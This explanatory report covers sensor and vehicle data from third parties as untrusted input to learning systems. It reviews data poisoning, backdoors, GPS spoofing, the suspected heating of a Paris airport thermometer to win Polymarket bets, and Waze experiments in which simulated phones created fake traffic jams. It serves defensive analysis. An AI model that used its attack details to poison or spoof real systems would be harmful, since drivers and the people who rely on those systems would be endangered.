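# Sensor and vehicle data controlled by third parties as untrusted input to learning systems

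## What third-party data is and how it reaches a learning system

A learning system is software whose behaviour comes from a model fitted to data, and the term includes the process that retrains the model. Many learning systems on and around roads depend on third-party data, which comes from sensors, vehicles or devices controlled by someone other than the system's operator. A navigation service collects movement data from its users' phones, a car maker collects camera images from cars it has sold, and a highway agency buys records of where drivers brake. The supplier is whoever controls the source, whether a driver, a fleet, a public agency, a data broker or the owner of a device. Internal data comes from instruments that the operator installs, maintains and can inspect.

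### Two points of entry

In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) distinguishes the training stage, when an algorithm fits a model to data, from the deployment stage, when the model makes predictions from new data. A reading that arrives at deployment affects an immediate decision, such as a route or a warning, while one that enters training changes the model and any later decision that depends on the changed part.

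The same reading is often used both immediately and as part of a historical record. According to Google's *Data foundation*, a technical page for the company's road-data product Roads Management Insights, aggregated data from Google Maps users gives the current speed on each road and, over time, a record of its normal traffic by hour and day of the week. The system relies mostly on current speeds for short routes, and on historical patterns for the more distant stretches of long routes. A wrong speed on a Monday morning can therefore misdirect drivers that morning and, if it stays in the archive, slightly shift what the system later treats as normal Monday traffic.

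### The main flows

Most drivers already contribute speed data through their phones or cars. Google combines it with data from local transport departments and with reports of crashes or roadworks that Maps users enter by hand, so a single traffic estimate can draw on several suppliers with little in common.

V2X, short for "vehicle-to-everything", covers radio messages between vehicles, and between vehicles and roadside equipment. Volkswagen has built more than two million cars with Car2X, its name for the technology, according to Volkswagen's *A milestone for greater road safety*. The cars exchange warnings with vehicles of any make at a range of 800 metres. Often a warning only produces a dashboard message, but Autocar's *How two million Volkswagens 'see' hazards before we do* describes how Car2X could also slow a car running the optional Travel Assist system for a queue that is not yet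 visible. Volkswagen (2025) says the information can help regulate acceleration in assisted lane changes on motorways. Vehicle messages can also change traffic lights. AASHTO Journal's *Utah DOT Connects V2X Network to More Snowplows* reports that Utah is connecting 259 snowploughs to nearly 1,275 signalised intersections so that the ploughs get a green light. None of this requires a trained model, since a fixed rule can turn a warning into braking. The messages become input to a learning system when someone archives them for training, or when a model in the receiving vehicle combines them with that vehicle's own sensor data, which is called cooperative perception.

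Roadside equipment also sends data to cars. Connected intersections in Utah broadcast the state of the traffic signal, the geometry of the junction and corrections to satellite positioning, which applications in the car process, according to the state's transport department (Utah DOT, 2026). A Utah DOT factsheet (2025) describes plans for 750 roadside units across Utah and Colorado and lists lidar, which measures distance with laser light, as a means of protecting road users. For the same deployment, the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) lists real-time alerts about weather, work zones and disabled vehicles. The roadside lidar's output is third-party data to every car that receives it, even though it is internal data to the agency that maintains the lidar.

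In *Automotive Data*, a research paper from the car-security company VicOne, Huq, Kropotov and colleagues describe how insurance rates are calculated from braking, speeding, acceleration, cornering and location. The readings come from the driver's phone, a dongle in the car's diagnostic port, or the communications unit that the manufacturer fitted. The paper also shows that readings can be used for something far from their original purpose. For example, wiper use, brake status and outside temperature can be combined to estimate the local weather.

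Buyers get video from commercial dashcams. The mapping company Bee Maps, for instance, has published an analysis of a harsh-braking event that one of its cameras recorded on Highway 101 near Camarillo, California, on 2 January 2026.

Carmakers are also starting to collect data from their customers' cars. According to Škoda's *Image and sensor data transmission*, the Volkswagen Group scheduled a programme for January 2026 in which cars send image and sensor data to improve driving functions if their owners consent. It was to begin with Volkswagen passenger cars and extend to the group's other brands. The maker designed the cameras, but it no longer decides where the car goes, who repairs it or whether anyone cleans the lens. In federated learning, the device computes a model update from its own data and sends only the update, so the operator never sees the images.

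### One reading, from instrument to model

One example is the hard-braking event, which *Hard-braking events as indicators of road segment crash risk* (Arora and Li, 2026) defines as a deceleration beyond 3 metres per second squared (m/s²). Arora and Li collected these events through Android Auto, Google's software for using a phone on a car's screen, and Google intends to offer the aggregated data to transport agencies. Suppose a phone's motion sensor takes the reading and an agency buys the resulting counts to train a model that ranks roads by danger.

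The phone's placement affects the signal before any software runs. A phone clamped to the dashboard moves with the car, but one lying on a seat also slides. Only the driver chooses the placement, and the driver has no particular reason to notice a problem. Calibration then relates the raw signal to a physical quantity. A motion sensor registers gravity along with braking, so the software has to correct for the phone's tilt. A five-degree error in the estimated tilt can add about 0.86 m/s² to the apparent deceleration (9.81 × sin 5°), enough to push ordinary braking at 2.2 m/s² over the threshold. The phone's maker can change the sensor's calibration, and the app's developer can change the tilt correction. Either could find the mistake by testing against an instrument in the car, but an agency that receives only counts could not.

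Firmware, the software built into a device, poses a risk on a larger scale, because one update can change how a very large number of phones smooth or sample the signal within days. The supplier may notice the resulting jump in the daily totals, but the agency may take it to mean that people have started driving worse.

The supplier then processes the readings by applying the threshold, discarding any that look faulty and adding up the rest. Data from cameras, lidar and radar needs more processing. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes how software filters, synchronises and calibrates the raw data, and sometimes fuses it, before recognition begins. More than one company may handle the data. Huq and colleagues found brokers that buy vehicle data from manufacturers, anonymise it, merge it with other data and resell it through their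 own interfaces. Each company in that sequence can alter a reading, and usually only a company that has kept the earlier version can detect the change.

Outsiders may be able to alter data during transmission. Huq and colleagues found vehicle data on public servers that use MQTT, a messaging protocol for connected devices, and they warn that many unsecured MQTT servers let any subscriber write data as well as read it. A digital signature would let the recipient detect changes made in transit, but not errors in the original measurements, such as those caused by a phone sliding on the seat.

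Selection determines which readings reach the model. The supplier can include only drivers who use its product, and the agency then chooses the months and the roads. If few of those drivers use a particular rural road, the data for that road will be sparse whatever its real condition, and the agency needs an independent traffic count to discover this. Finally, someone must label the data to give it meaning. Arora and Li interpret hard braking as an evasive manoeuvre, although a driver may also brake hard after noticing a red light late. To test whether hard braking predicts crashes, they needed police crash records, and they note that reporting standards differ between regions. In video, paid annotators usually mark the pedestrians and vehicles. Whoever writes the labels can alter them, but a second person who independently labels a sample has a fair chance of noticing.

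### How internal and third-party data differ

An agency with its own detectors in the road can go back through every one of these steps, but a buyer of data normally receives only the final output. Google's *Roads Management Insights overview* lists what a customer receives, which is trip durations and speed levels that run from normal to heavy traffic jam. The heaviest level becomes available only on 8 October 2026, so a model that a customer trained on the earlier levels will receive a value that was not in its training data. Google does publish such changes. Its *Roads Management Insights release notes* announce replacements for several data fields and state that Google will fill both old and new fields until the old ones end. This is good practice, but the customer still cannot recompute a speed from the underlying phone data.

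| | Internal data | Third-party data |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Staff can visit the instrument and test it | The operator mostly sees output; a visit needs the supplier's consent |
| Maintenance | The operator sets the schedule and keeps the log | The supplier decides; a private driver may do nothing |
| Raw records | The operator can store the original signal and process it again | Often only the processed result: Google delivers durations and speed levels |
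| Notice of changes | The operator can approve an update before it takes effect | Depends on the contract and the supplier's habits; Google publishes release notes, while a driver who moves a phone informs nobody |
| Incentives | Staff generally need accurate data, though they may neglect upkeep to save money | The supplier may profit from volume, from privacy or from a particular result |
| Recourse | Repair, replacement, retraining of staff | Complaint, refund or cancellation; for an anonymous driver, usually just exclusion |

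An operator has more control over internal data than over third-party data, and more evidence about it, but internal data is not necessarily better. An agency's neglected detector can be less accurate than a fleet's well-kept one. People can deceive an operator's own sensors too. In their 2024 survey, *Data Poisoning Attacks in Intelligent Transportation Systems*, Wang, Wang and Ban list false satellite-positioning signals, recorded laser pulses played back to a lidar, and bright light that blinds a camera. Gupta and Passerone describe an experiment in which researchers used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and a classifier read it as 80. The instrument's owner has a better chance of finding out afterwards that its data was wrong, because it has the device, its logs and the original images.

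### What "untrusted" means

In security engineering, untrusted input is data that a program must check before using because it comes from a source the program's owner does not control. Calling data untrusted does not imply that it is false. A bank's website, for example, checks what every customer types into a form, even though nearly all of them answer honestly.

*AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and American, Australian, New Zealand and British partners, warns that third-party data may be inaccurate "either unintentionally or through malicious intent". It tells organisations to verify a dataset as far as possible before taking it in, and to protect it from alteration afterwards. Inspecting data once, at the time of purchase, is not enough, because a model can change whenever it learns from new data. *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial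 Intelligence in Autonomous Driving* (Dede, Naydenov and colleagues, 2021) makes the same argument for cars and asks manufacturers to validate both data and models throughout their working life.

### Error, self-interest and attack

Bad data has three broad causes. The first is honest error, such as a dirty lens, an outdated map or a phone whose owner is riding a bus. The second is self-interested misreporting by people who may wish the system no harm. For example, a driver who wants a lower insurance premium might leave his phone at home on the nights he drives fast. The third is hostile attack, in which someone tries to make the system fail or steer it against its users' interests. Wang and colleagues list motives that include disrupting traffic, extortion, cheating toll systems, political violence and economic sabotage. The second and third categories overlap, since toll cheating could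 belong to either.

The cause of a false report affects which remedies work. Averaging many reports largely cancels independent errors. If 100 cars each misstate their speed by a typical 10 km/h, some too high and some too low, their average is typically wrong by only about 1 km/h. If one faulty update makes all 100 report 10 km/h too little, the average is wrong by the full 10 km/h, and adding more cars with the same update does not help. Self-interested reports also tend to err in one direction, because the people who send them want similar things. An attacker can study the checks and choose false values that pass them.

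Attacks can enter a learning system when it makes a decision or when it is trained. Decision-time manipulation uses false input to change the system's output without changing the model. NIST calls an important form of this "evasion". Poisoning introduces false data or false model updates into training, which changes the model. Wang and colleagues knowingly use "data poisoning" for both kinds of attack, while NIST uses "poisoning" only for attacks on training.

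A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants by poisoning and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a particular sticker on a road sign. The attacker therefore usually needs some influence over both the training data and what the system later sees. In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many independent sources, which undermines any method that treats agreement among many reports as evidence. Wang and colleagues cite work on ghost vehicles, cars that exist only as data, which create a false traffic jam and so change the routes that real drivers receive.

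### What outside data offers

Operators accept these risks because outside data covers places where they have no instruments. Police crash reports are the usual basis for judging how dangerous a road is, but a quiet local road can go years without a crash. Arora and Li compared ten years of public crash data from California and Virginia with hard-braking events from Android Auto, and found hard braking on 18 times as many road segments as had reported crashes. Segments with more hard braking also had higher crash rates, after the analysis allowed for traffic volume, road type, slope and other features. The rate of hard braking was about 70 times the state's freeway average at one merge between two Californian freeways, where a crash had occurred roughly every six weeks for a decade. The result is an association, and it comes from a company that plans to sell the data, but a moderate bias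 would not erase so large a gain in coverage. Public agencies are also interested in such data. Sakhare, Desai and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of record in *Connected Vehicle Trajectory Data to Screen Network for Hard-Braking and Hard-Acceleration Events*, part of a research programme of Indiana's transport department and Purdue University.

The other benefit is that a vehicle can learn about things its own sensors miss. As Shivam points out in *V2X explained*, cameras, radar and lidar detect only what is in their line of sight. Radio messages do not have this limit. *It starts with a signal*, by Volkswagen's software company CARIAD, gives the example of a car that has broken down just after a sharp bend in a forest, where, without a warning, an approaching driver would have a few seconds to react. The example does not measure how many collisions the system prevents. The main difficulty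 with this kind of data is that the warning is most useful while the broken-down car is still out of sight, when the receiving vehicle cannot use its own sensors to check whether the car is there.

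## Why data from outside cannot be assumed reliable

### Error that nobody intends

An operator that cannot check a report directly has to rely on the source's past accuracy, but a source can become less accurate without anyone intending it. Sensors drift as they age. If a roadside thermometer gains 0.1 °C a month, its readings will be 3.6 °C too high after three years, but the change is too gradual to set off an alarm for sudden jumps. If the operator retrains its model every month on recent readings, the model will learn the error too. A freshly calibrated thermometer placed beside the old one would reveal the drift, but the sensor's owner decides whether anyone makes that comparison.

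A working sensor can also give misleading readings because of its location. A thermometer on a sunny wall correctly measures air that the wall has warmed, but that reading is little help in predicting ice on the road. Weather can also affect accuracy, as it does with low-cost dust sensors, which estimate the mass of particles in the air from the light they scatter. In humid air many particles take up water and swell, so the sensor tends to report more dust than a reference station, which removes most of the water before measuring. A correction developed in a dry summer may therefore fail in a wet autumn.

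Traffic estimates are easily distorted when few phones report. If three phones report from a street where traffic moves at 50 km/h, and one belongs to a courier who has parked, their average speed is 33 km/h. With thirty phones, the same courier lowers the average only to about 48 km/h. The problem is worst on quiet roads, where the operator is also least likely to have its own detector.

Data can also be out of date, because many feeds smooth their values by averaging them over several minutes. If traffic suddenly slows from 100 km/h to 20, a ten-minute average is still 60 km/h five minutes later. In that time, a car approaching at 100 km/h covers more than 8 km. Someone planning next year's roadworks can ignore this lag, but a queue warning that arrives five minutes late may be useless.

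Engineers measure such errors by comparing the outside source with a reference instrument, and they usually report two figures. The bias is the average signed error, and the mean absolute error is the average size of the error. A speed feed that reads 8 km/h too high half the time and 8 km/h too low the other half has zero bias but a mean absolute error of 8 km/h. A feed that always reads 8 km/h too high has the same mean absolute error, but subtracting 8 km/h from each reading corrects it completely. Both figures may differ on roads or in seasons where nobody has made the comparison.

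Two accurate sources can also disagree because they measure different things. A detector in the road records the speed of each vehicle that passes one point, while speeds from phones are often calculated from the time vehicles take to cover a stretch of road. If equal numbers of vehicles pass at 60 and at 120 km/h, the detector's average is 90 km/h. Over one kilometre, the slow vehicles take 60 seconds and the fast ones 30. The average is 45 seconds, which corresponds to 80 km/h. A model trained on detector data and later supplied with phone data would receive speeds 10 km/h lower for the same traffic.

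An unannounced firmware update can produce a similar step in the data. An operator has some chance of recognising this if the data includes the model of each device, because a real slowdown in traffic affects every brand of phone at once, while a faulty update affects only some. Suppliers often remove the device model before delivery, sometimes for good privacy reasons.

A source can also stop sending data. In mid-May 2026, about 400,000 home weather stations lost the signal that brought them weather information. franceinfo's *Un matin, plus rien !* (2026) attributes the outage to a commercial disagreement between the brand, La Crosse Technology, and eMessage, the company that broadcast the information. The owners had no part in the dispute and could not repair the stations. An outage like this is easy to notice if the receiving software records a gap. Software that repeats the last value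 instead produces false data, and a temperature that stays at 14 °C all night might be mistaken for the effect of cloudy weather.

### The Paris temperature readings

A contract that pays out on a single reading gives people a motive to falsify that reading. In April 2026, two brief temperature spikes at Paris-Charles de Gaulle airport decided bets on Polymarket, an American platform where users wager on future events. Polymarket used readings from the airport's official weather station to settle bets on the day's highest temperature in Paris. Météo-France, the national weather service, runs the station, so the readings were third-party data for Polymarket. Météo-France suspects tampering, but by late April nobody had publicly confirmed the cause.

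Temperature spikes on 6 and 15 April each set the official high for the day. On 6 April the temperature jumped from about 18 °C to 21 °C at around 7 p.m. and then fell over the next hour, according to the Météo-France data in The Spokesman-Review's *France investigates temperature spikes that led to big payouts on Polymarket*. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026) gives a peak of 22 °C, citing the broadcaster BFMTV. The second spike was sharper. The temperature had reached 18.8 °C in the late afternoon and the air was already cooling when the reading rose from 16.9 to 21.9 °C in 12 minutes, according to station records reported in The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*. By 10 p.m. it was back at about 16 °C.

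Users had bet roughly $1.4 million on the two days' temperatures, and each day's volume was more than double the usual for Paris that month. Kennedy and colleagues report that one user won $14,000 on the first day, although Clubic's *L'arnaque la plus improbable de 2026* (2026) gives the sum as $16,500. On the second day, one trader made more than $21,000 by betting that 18 °C would not be the high. The large volume alone proves little, because people who merely notice a strange reading also bet on it. The timing of individual purchases is more suspicious. Bubblemaps, a blockchain analysis company, found a trader who had bought shortly before the second spike and earned 180 times the stake, according to ΤΑ ΝΕΑ's *Polymarket* (2026), and the account that won on 6 April was only a few days old.

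People outside Météo-France were the first to notice the spikes, or at least the first to speak up. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist who runs a weather-risk company, had set his phone to alert him to extreme swings. His company certifies readings from the station for insurance policies that pay out automatically when the weather meets a stated condition, so he had a commercial reason to watch it. Members of the weather association Infoclimat also flagged the first spike, and some people on its forum suggested user error. After the second spike, they turned to the bets.

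The physical evidence was fairly strong. No neighbouring station recorded a similar change, ΤΑ ΝΕΑ reports, and humidity at the airport fell abruptly during the second spike. Heating air from 16.9 to 21.9 °C without adding or removing moisture lowers its relative humidity by about a quarter, for example from 60% to 44%. A heater held near the sensor would produce this drop, but so would a real gust of warmer air with the same moisture. The lack of a similar change at neighbouring stations is therefore stronger evidence than the drop in humidity. Hallali thought the precision of the second spike suggested a portable heating device. Others online proposed a hairdryer or a lighter, and these remain theories.

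After its technicians examined the data and inspected the station, Météo-France filed a complaint with the airport police for tampering with an automated data-processing system. French law punishes that offence with up to seven years in prison and a fine of €300,000. The public prosecutor in Bobigny took on the case and told reporters that nobody had filed a complaint against Polymarket. When Clubic published its account in late April, the police had arrested nobody. According to that account, reporters from *Le Monde* found that the station had a one-metre fence beside a public road and no camera pointing at it, and that someone had since added a small padlock to the door of the sensor's shelter.

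Polymarket moved its Paris bets to the station at Le Bourget airport on 19 April and did not reverse the payouts. The bets still rely on one station, as critics pointed out, so anyone who could heat the sensor there would have the same opportunity.

The reading fed a payout rule, not a learning system, and this affects how much harm one false value can do. The rule used only the day's maximum, so the spike of 15 April raised the result by the full 3.1 °C. In a model that used the average of April's thirty daily highs, the same spike would have moved the average by about 0.1 °C. A model that predicts extreme days is more exposed, because it learns from the kind of value that a brief spike produces. Crews and air traffic controllers also rely on airport weather data for take-off calculations and the choice of runway, and Hallali warned that a mistake there could be dangerous.

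### Where tampering can occur

If someone did heat the sensor in Paris, the electronics worked correctly and recorded air that really was hot. Interference at the instrument leaves every later step intact, and it usually requires someone to be nearby. Cars have more instruments to interfere with. Wang and colleagues list cameras, lidars and satellite receivers, and a study from Óbuda University in Budapest and the University of Oslo also names radar as a possible target, according to Help Net Security's *Connected cars are racing ahead, but security is stuck in neutral* (2025).

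Almost every record from a vehicle depends on satellite positioning. A receiver works out its distance from several satellites by timing their signals, which travel about 300 metres in a millionth of a second. The signals are weak when they reach the ground, so someone who transmits stronger imitations with slightly altered timing can shift the position that the receiver calculates. A correct speed is then recorded on the wrong road. For example, a phone moving through a car park at 5 km/h might appear on the motorway next to it. Reflections from tall buildings cause smaller errors of the same kind without any attacker. Jamming, which drowns the signals in noise, is less deceptive because the receiver generally loses its position.

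Software inside the device can alter a reading after the sensor has taken it. The owner has the easiest access, since nobody can stop drivers from plugging equipment into their own cars, and someone who controls an app's reporting channel may be able to simulate a car entirely. Intruders can also gain access over a network. In 2015 security researchers remotely reached the entertainment system of a Jeep Cherokee and interfered with its steering and brakes, after which Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles in the United States to update the software. The researchers took control of the car without altering its data, but an intruder who reaches the network that links the brakes and steering may also be able to falsify the values the car reports about them.

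The exposure of these devices to attack is hard to judge. Researchers at Télécom SudParis, a French engineering school, scanned the operating systems used in current cars for already documented flaws (Help Net Security, *The automotive software vulnerabilities hiding in your dashboard*, 2026). They counted 1,203 in one version of Automotive Grade Linux and eight in Eclipse S-CORE, partly because Linux includes far more software and partly because more people look for its flaws. The team then tried one attack on three systems. It knocked a service offline on Red Hat's AutoSD and on Tesla's software but failed on Android Automotive, even though the flaw had the same severity score on all three. The tests ran in software containers on a laboratory bench, without the manufacturers' own hardware protections, so they do not establish that the attack would work on a car on the road.

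The fourth place is the supplier's cloud, along with the apps and websites connected to it. In a study published in *Software Quality Journal*, Srijita Basu, Miroslaw Staron and three colleagues at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology examined 413 reported vulnerabilities in automotive software. According to Sözcü's *Sürücülerin her gün farkında olmadan kullandığı özellik*, they collected records for January 2022 to September 2024 from the US National Vulnerability Database, checked them against other security sources, and classified each flaw by the software affected, its severity and the stage of development at which it arose. External applications, which include mobile apps, websites and cloud services, were the largest category, with 36.2% of the flaws. New Atlas' *Your car's smartest features are opening doors for hackers* reports that their share was little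 more than a third as large in research covering 2010 to 2019.

The shift is plausible. *Understanding the Changing Landscape of Automotive Software Vulnerabilities* (Basu and Staron, 2025) had already described how internet connections changed the software that cars need. But a share can grow because flaws become more common in apps or because more people look for them there, and it is impossible to distinguish these two effects from the figures alone. Market Business News notes that public disclosures depend on what researchers and companies happen to find and report.

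About 45% of the 413 flaws were rated high severity and another 16% critical, compared with only 5% rated critical in an earlier study. Severity measures how bad the consequences could be if someone exploited a flaw, not how often attackers have done so. Only 17 automotive flaws from the period appear in the US cybersecurity agency's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. The true number could be higher, because undetected attacks never enter the catalogue.

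The Swedish team also ran five scanning tools over 20 open-source projects used in cars or to build car software, and found 827 vulnerable libraries (packages of ready-made code). Chip.pl's *Nieoczywiste zagrożenia dla samochodów* (2026) adds that different projects share many of these components, so one flaw could affect several competing brands. An operator who buys data from three suppliers to reduce the risk that all of them fail together therefore has reason to doubt that the three are independent. However, the 20 projects may not represent the industry, and a car that uses related software may not contain the vulnerable version.

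For a learning system, it matters whether a flaw lets an outsider write data or only read it, and classifying flaws by software, severity and stage does not show this. In December 2024, researchers revealed that location data from around 800,000 Volkswagen Group vehicles had been accessible online through an outside company's unsecured cloud credentials. This was a serious breach of privacy, but copying location records does not change them. Some credentials also allow writing, so exposing them lets outsiders alter the data as well. *Towards Understanding and Characterizing Vulnerabilities in Intelligent Connected Vehicles through Real-World Exploits* (2026) gives a partial idea of how common each kind of access is in a different set of flaws. It lists 112 information leaks, 75 weak or unencrypted passwords and 36 cases of interception, together about a third of the total. Most leaks expose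 data without altering it, while a stolen password may permit anything its owner could do.

The four places also differ in how much data an attacker can alter. A person with a heater affects one weather station, whereas an intruder in a supplier's cloud could alter the records of a whole fleet while every car keeps working normally. The buyer might then search the data for traces of the change, but there is a mathematical limit to what such a search can find.

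### What the data alone cannot reveal

Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson (2026) study controllers that engineers compute directly from recordings of a machine's behaviour, without a physical model of it, in *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data*. They prove three limits on what engineers can establish from such recordings when an attacker may have altered some of them.

Their machine obeys two equations:

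x(k+1) = A·x(k) + B·u(k)

y(k) = C·x(k)

Here k is the time step, x is the machine's internal state, u is the command it receives, and y is the list of sensor readings. The matrices A and B determine how the state responds to commands, and C, the measurement structure, determines how each sensor's reading depends on the state. The operator knows none of the three matrices and has only the recorded commands and readings. The commands and some sensors' readings are in protected storage, and the other readings are in unprotected storage. The operator knows which readings are protected. The attacker knows everything about the machine and the data, and can change the unprotected readings in any way. Shinohara and colleagues concede that such an attacker is unrealistic, but they chose it because a worst-case guarantee has to hold even against an attacker this strong.

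Two brakes, A and B, illustrate the first limit. Each has one sensor that measures hydraulic pressure and another that measures the force with which the brake grips the disc. The operator keeps the pressure logs in protected storage, but the force logs are on a supplier's server. Brake A produces 0.2 kilonewtons (kN) of force for each bar of pressure, and brake B produces 0.3. Suppose the force log for brake A is accurate, but an attacker subtracts 0.1 kN per bar from the force log for brake B.

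| Pressure (protected) | Brake A, honest force log | Brake B, true force | Attacker's change | Brake B, altered force log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 bar | 10 kN | 15 kN | −5 kN | 10 kN |
| 100 bar | 20 kN | 30 kN | −10 kN | 20 kN |
| 75 bar | 15 kN | 22.5 kN | −7.5 kN | 15 kN |

The altered record of brake B is identical to the unaltered record of brake A, so any detector that uses only the record must give the same result for both. It will either miss the attack or wrongly flag an honest supplier's record. A better algorithm cannot solve this, because the data contain no difference to detect. A longer recording does not help either, since the attacker can apply the same subtraction at every moment.

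The general proof has the same form. It uses an unprotected sensor i and another sensor j whose readings are not all zero. A second machine has the same A and B, but its sensor i measures what the first machine's sensor i does plus α times whatever sensor j measures, so its unaltered reading would be yᵢ + α·yⱼ. The attacker subtracts α·yⱼ, which leaves yᵢ, exactly what the first machine would have recorded. In the brake example, α is 0.1. The attacker alters only one sensor's log, so knowing that at most one log in ten is false does not help the operator.

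The second limit is that unprotected data cannot rule out any possibility that the protected data leaves open. The protected pressure log and the recorded commands show how pressure responds to the pump, but they contain no information about force. The force log suggests a ratio of 0.2 kN per bar, although the true ratio could be 0.3 or 0.9 if the attacker subtracted the right amount from the readings. In general, any machine that fits the protected data also fits the full data if we assume the attacker caused the whole difference between its true readings and the stored ones.

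The unprotected force log therefore cannot improve a worst-case guarantee, which must hold for every possible machine and every possible force log. One possible log contains only zeros. With that log, even the best design method that uses all the data has only the protected data to work from, so its worst result can be no better than that of the best method that uses protected data alone. It is also no worse, because a method can ignore the force log.

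Unprotected data can still be useful, even though it cannot be assumed reliable. If 99 suppliers in 100 are honest, a controller that uses their force logs will usually perform better than one that has no data on how hard its brakes grip. But the operator has no guarantee when the logs come from the dishonest supplier. Whether that is acceptable depends on the application, and many operators would accept it for a route suggestion but fewer would for a brake.

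The third limit concerns safety. Suppose the force must never exceed 25 kN. A controller relying on the stored log might hold the pressure at 100 bar, for a predicted force of 20 kN. If the brake is really type B, the force is 30 kN and the controller has already broken the limit. Shinohara and colleagues prove that whenever an unprotected reading has a hard limit, and at least one protected sensor has a nonzero reading when the controller takes over, some machine that fits all the recorded data violates the limit at that moment. The recordings therefore cannot rule out a violation, although the proof does not show that the real machine commits one. They advise keeping every reading that has a hard safety limit in protected storage.

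All three results assume that the operator has only the recordings. The operator could tell brake A from brake B with a single trustworthy measurement of the force at a known pressure. The paper's remedy, Secure DeePC, relies on clean live measurements to reconstruct the damaged log.

Knowing how sensor readings should relate helps in the same way. Suppose an engineer has fitted three force sensors to one brake and calibrated them so that all three should show the same value. If they read 20, 20 and 28 kN, something is wrong, and if at most one of them can be false, it must be the third. Without the calibration, the third sensor might simply respond 1.4 times as strongly, so nobody could tell whether the log is false. Extra sensors therefore protect the operator only if the operator reliably knows how their readings relate. Buyers of outside data often don't know this, because the supplier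 chose and calibrated the instruments.

The theorem covers linear machines, in which doubling the state doubles every reading, and it does not automatically extend to a neural network that recognises pedestrians. Its central argument is more general. Whenever an unaltered record of one possible world matches an altered record of another, no test of the record can distinguish the two worlds. Allowing more complicated machines adds possible worlds, so it does not remove the ambiguity. An operator can remove it only with a reason from outside the record to exclude one of the worlds, such as knowing that the manufacturer never built brake B.

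Real attackers are also weaker than the one in the proof. To forge the log of brake B, that attacker had to know the pressure at every moment and adjust every entry to match. If an intruder has access to the force log but not the pressure log, and pastes in readings of 8, 12 and 14 kN from another braking test, the combined record shows more force at 75 bar than at 100. An operator who knows that force is proportional to pressure can tell that something is wrong, even without knowing the ratio. The attacker may also start tampering only after some data has been collected. If the operator has good reason to believe that the first month of data is genuine, they can learn the ratio from that month and investigate when it changes, although fitting a new brake would also change the ratio.

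The suspected tampering in Paris would fit this weaker kind of attack. Someone with a heater can warm one sensor for a few minutes but cannot warm the air at the neighbouring stations, and meteorologists know roughly how temperatures at nearby places relate. That knowledge let them check the sensor against its neighbours, as calibration makes it possible to check the three brake sensors against each other. A slower, smaller rise of perhaps one degree over an afternoon could still have decided a bet and would have been much harder to distinguish from ordinary weather.

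## False traffic reports in navigation and signal control

A navigation service compares data from phones that appear to be on the same road, much as meteorologists could check the Paris thermometer against separate instruments nearby. But the service has more trouble confirming that the phones belong to different people, or that they are on the road at all.

### From position reports to a route

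A phone's report contains little more than a position and a time. In *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2016) studied the navigation app Waze and found that it sent the phone's position every two minutes while open. A service can use such reports to work out which road the phone is on, and can calculate its speed by dividing the distance between two positions by the time between them. A car that covers 1.5 miles in two minutes, for example, has averaged 45 mph. The service then combines the speeds of all the cars that recently used that stretch of road into a single figure.

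The service must forecast traffic on stretches the driver will reach later. It can start from the road's usual speed at that hour and lower it if today's traffic is slower. It then adds up the expected times for the stretches of each possible route and picks the route with the lowest total. Waze repeats this calculation during the trip and diverts the driver once a detour becomes faster. A false jam therefore diverts drivers only if it makes their route appear slower than the best alternative.

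### The Waze experiments

Gang Wang and his colleagues, mostly at the University of California, Santa Barbara, tested how much false data it takes to put a traffic jam on the Waze map. They used simulated phones to send invented positions to the live service. To avoid misdirecting real drivers, they chose rural roads and usually worked between 3 and 5 a.m. They also picked areas with many alternative local routes, so that a fake jam would not divert anyone's long-distance trip. Throughout each test they scanned the area for other Waze users and stopped if one came near, which happened twice. Their university's review board approved the study. The tests probably affected no real drivers, but the scans could not detect people who had set the app to "invisible".

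On three roads in Texas, one slow simulated car was enough to make Waze show a jam when no real users were around. Waze displayed congestion at speeds below 40 mph on a highway with a 65 mph limit, below 20 on a local road with a 45 mph limit, and below 15 on a residential street with a 25 mph limit. The team got the same results on 18 more roads in five other states and British Columbia. No averaging method could have prevented this, because there was only one report to average. A service could wait for a second car or fall back on the road's usual speed, but it would then be slower to warn drivers about real jams on quiet roads.

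A fake jam lasted 25 to 30 minutes if nobody else drove past, and disappeared within two to five minutes once the combined speed returned to normal. In another test, the jam stayed on the map for the full 50 minutes while three slow simulated cars passed every ten minutes and two fast ones represented honest drivers.

The team also reported invented accidents and road closures at more than 50 locations. These stayed on the map for about half an hour unless other users reported that nothing was there. Google Maps also displayed the false events without verifying them, but it did not display the false congestion. A company that uses another service's data may therefore take in its false reports.

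### How the averaging rule treats a majority

To find out how Waze combined conflicting reports, Gang Wang and colleagues sent groups of slow and fast simulated cars past the same place and recorded the speed on the map. A plain mean did not fit the results. They inferred this rule instead:

speed = (N₁ × speed of the larger group + N₂ × mean speed of all cars) ÷ (N₁ + N₂)

N₁ is the number of cars in the larger group and N₂ the number in the smaller one. Suppose real traffic on a local road is moving at 45 mph and an attacker reports false cars at 5 mph. With three false cars and two real ones, the mean speed is (3 × 5 + 2 × 45) ÷ 5 = 21 mph. The rule gives (3 × 5 + 2 × 21) ÷ 5 = 11.4 mph. The table also shows how long two miles would take at each speed.

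| Cars reporting | Plain mean | Inferred rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5 real | 45 mph (2 min 40 s) | 45 mph (2 min 40 s) |
| 2 false, 3 real | 29 mph (4 min 8 s) | 38.6 mph (3 min 7 s) |
| 3 false, 2 real | 21 mph (5 min 43 s) | 11.4 mph (10 min 32 s) |

Three false cars push the inferred rule's estimate below this road's congestion threshold of 20 mph, while the plain mean stays just above it. Only the inferred rule would then divert drivers onto a six-minute detour. With two false cars, the inferred rule is more accurate than the mean, since its estimate is 6.4 mph too low instead of 16 mph.

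Rearranging the formula shows why. The smaller group's influence on the result equals the square of its share of the cars, so a 40% minority has only 16% of the influence (0.4 × 0.4) and the majority has the other 84%. This protects the estimate as long as most reports are honest, but it suppresses the honest reports once most are false.

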